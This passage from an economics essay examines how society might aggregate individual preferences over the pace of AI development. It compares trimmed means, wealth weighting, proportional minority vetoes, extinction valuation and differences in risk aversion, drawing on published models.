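| 1% | −$765 |
| 5% | −$613 |
| 10% | −$69 |

Leaving out 0.01 percent at each end would remove about 27,000 people from the top of the list. That would exclude all ten billionaires, if they were added, but keep nearly all of the gravely ill. Leaving out 1 percent removes every gravely ill person but only a tenth of the fearful, so the mean drops to minus $765. Leaving out 10 percent removes the fearful too, and the mean is close to zero because most of the remaining people have little at stake. Trimming until only the middle of the list is left gives the median, minus $100.

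Trimming removes mistakes, such as an answer with three extra zeros, and prevents one person from determining the result by naming an enormous sum. But this question is about the people who give extreme values. If the groups with strong preferences at each end differ in size, removing the same number of people from both ends favours the larger group, because it eliminates the smaller one first.

### Giving each person equal weight

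A dollar usually matters less to someone who has more money. One way to allow for this is to count each payment as a share of what the person can raise. Suppose most people can raise $100,000 but the investors and developers can raise $1 million. Their $10,000 is then 1 percent of what they can raise, the same share as $1,000 for other people. Counting it as $1,000 reduces their contribution to the mean from $200 to $20, and the mean falls from $150 to minus $30.

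This weighting assumes that a dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich, which economists call a risk aversion of 1. If risk aversion is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to that person, and the investors and developers contribute only $2, which makes the mean minus $48. Most estimates of risk aversion are above 1, so the case for some weighting is strong, but the exact weights are open to dispute. Weighted payments also can't show whether the winners could compensate the losers, because the winners would have to pay in unweighted dollars.

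Weighting by wealth doesn't account for the dead-anyway effect, which may lead a patient with a 50 percent chance of dying this year to offer all their money. If payments from the gravely ill counted for half as much to correct for this, they would add $500 to the mean instead of $1,000, and the mean would be minus $350. This would measure sacrifice more accurately, but it seems perverse to discount a person's wish to live because they are likely to die.

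*The Economics of p(doom)* discusses similar choices about whether a well-intentioned AI should maximise total welfare, average welfare or the welfare of whoever is worst off. One general formula covers all three, with one parameter for how much inequality matters and another for how much population size matters. The paper concludes that any choice would conflict with what some people want, so even an AI that cared about human welfare could produce bad outcomes for many of them. The paper's own calculations leave out inequality.

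A rule that counts only the worst-off person's interests could favour faster AI development. A young person dying of cancer is among the worst off today, and a catastrophe could not shorten that person's life by much. The rule could favour even a dangerous gamble on an earlier cure, because everyone else's losses would not count. A total or an average at least includes those losses.

A plain head count goes furthest towards equal weight, and in this example the cautious side wins it by 65 percent to 8.

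### Letting minorities block the worst options

A society could also let minorities reject options they find intolerable, without putting a price on anything. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a group might decide which options are acceptable. One rule accepts every option that at least a fixed share of people approve of. This rule can't distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from the united opposition of a group that would suffer badly.

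They therefore propose a rule that gives each minority a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and ranks it near the bottom. In a group with 10 percent of the population, each member must prefer more than 90 percent of the other possibilities to that option.

Suppose society is considering 20 possible paces for AI. The fearful, who are 10 percent of adults, could block the fastest pace if they all disapproved of it and ranked it last. The 8 percent who want AI faster could likewise block the slowest. The gravely ill couldn't block any pace on their own, because they would need to prefer more than 99 percent of the options to the one they rejected, and with 20 options they can prefer at most 19, or 95 percent. The 65 percent who want AI slower could block up to 12 paces if they all agreed that slower was better and disapproved of those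 12.

These vetoes don't depend on money, so people would gain nothing by claiming that delay was worth $1 million to them instead of $10,000. But the rule still doesn't account for how much is at stake. A group's power depends on its size and how much its members agree, so a tiny group whose lives depend on the decision has almost no power. Dong and colleagues also developed a version that makes popular options harder to block, which would further weaken small groups that oppose something most people approve of.

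### One person's death and everyone's

Every version of the calculation so far treats a catastrophe as a large number of separate deaths. People may care more about extinction than that. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare a person who cares only about themselves with one who cares about their whole family line. In their model, *m* is the yearly risk of an individual death and *M* is the yearly risk of human extinction. The selfish person gives the welfare they would have in *t* years a weight of

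(1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 − *M*)^*t*

so it makes no difference to them which of the two risks kills them. For a family whose births exactly replace its deaths, the weight is (1 − *M*)^*t*. The individual risk has dropped out because a new member takes the place of each one who dies, but nobody can replace a family after extinction.

Fearful people who think this way would pay more than $10,000 to avoid an added extinction risk of 0.1 percent. If they valued humanity's survival three times as much as their own remaining lives, they would pay $30,000 each, and the mean willingness to pay for speed would fall to minus $1,850. The amount the gravely ill would pay for speed would not rise in the same way, because their deaths would not mean humanity's extinction. Adding up the values people place on their own lives may therefore understate how much they would pay for delay.

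But Growiec and Prettner also describe an effect in the opposite direction. They argue that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, because people have less reason to make sacrifices for a future that is less likely to happen. Suppose humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction every year, which gives it an expected future of 100 years. Lowering the risk by one percentage point for a single year would add about one year to that future. If the risk were 5 percent every year, the expected future would be 20 years, and the same reduction would add a fifth of a year.

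Whether the incentive weakens depends on what a payment buys. If it removes a tenth of one year's risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is a tenth of a year whether p(doom) is high or low. People with a high p(doom) and people with a lower one would then have equal reason to pay.

### Whose tolerance for risk decides

Attitudes to risk can also differ greatly between people, and *The Economics of p(doom)* shows how much that could affect the average. It asks what risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept in exchange for economic growth of 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the answers are:

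| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

If nine people have a risk aversion of 1.5 and a tenth has a risk aversion of 1, the median acceptable risk is 0.28 percent, but the mean is 4.8 percent, 17 times as high. That mean is far more risk than nine of the ten would accept and less than the tenth would.

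The paper warns that the actual decision might not reflect any average. A few political leaders or heads of AI companies could decide for everyone, and their careers and public statements suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". Under this "dictatorial mode" of combining preferences, humanity could act as though it were much less risk-averse than the average or median person, or even as though it enjoyed risk. The calculations for a risk aversion of 1 or less are partly meant to represent this possibility.

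This is a reasonable worry, but careers and public statements are weak evidence of how much risk someone would accept. According to the paper, competition or geopolitics might make decision-makers feel forced to take the gamble. An executive who fears losing to a rival can behave exactly like one who doesn't fear extinction. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both said they wanted to slow the pace of AI, which is hard to explain if they simply like risk.

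There is also a case for letting a few people decide, because they may know more about AI than the public, and an average of everyone's willingness to pay includes many guesses. But people who know more about a danger don't necessarily share the public's attitude towards it. If two people agreed that a faster pace would bring growth of 30 percent a year and a 1 percent risk of extinction, the one with a risk aversion of 1 would accept it and the one with a risk aversion of 1.5 would refuse.
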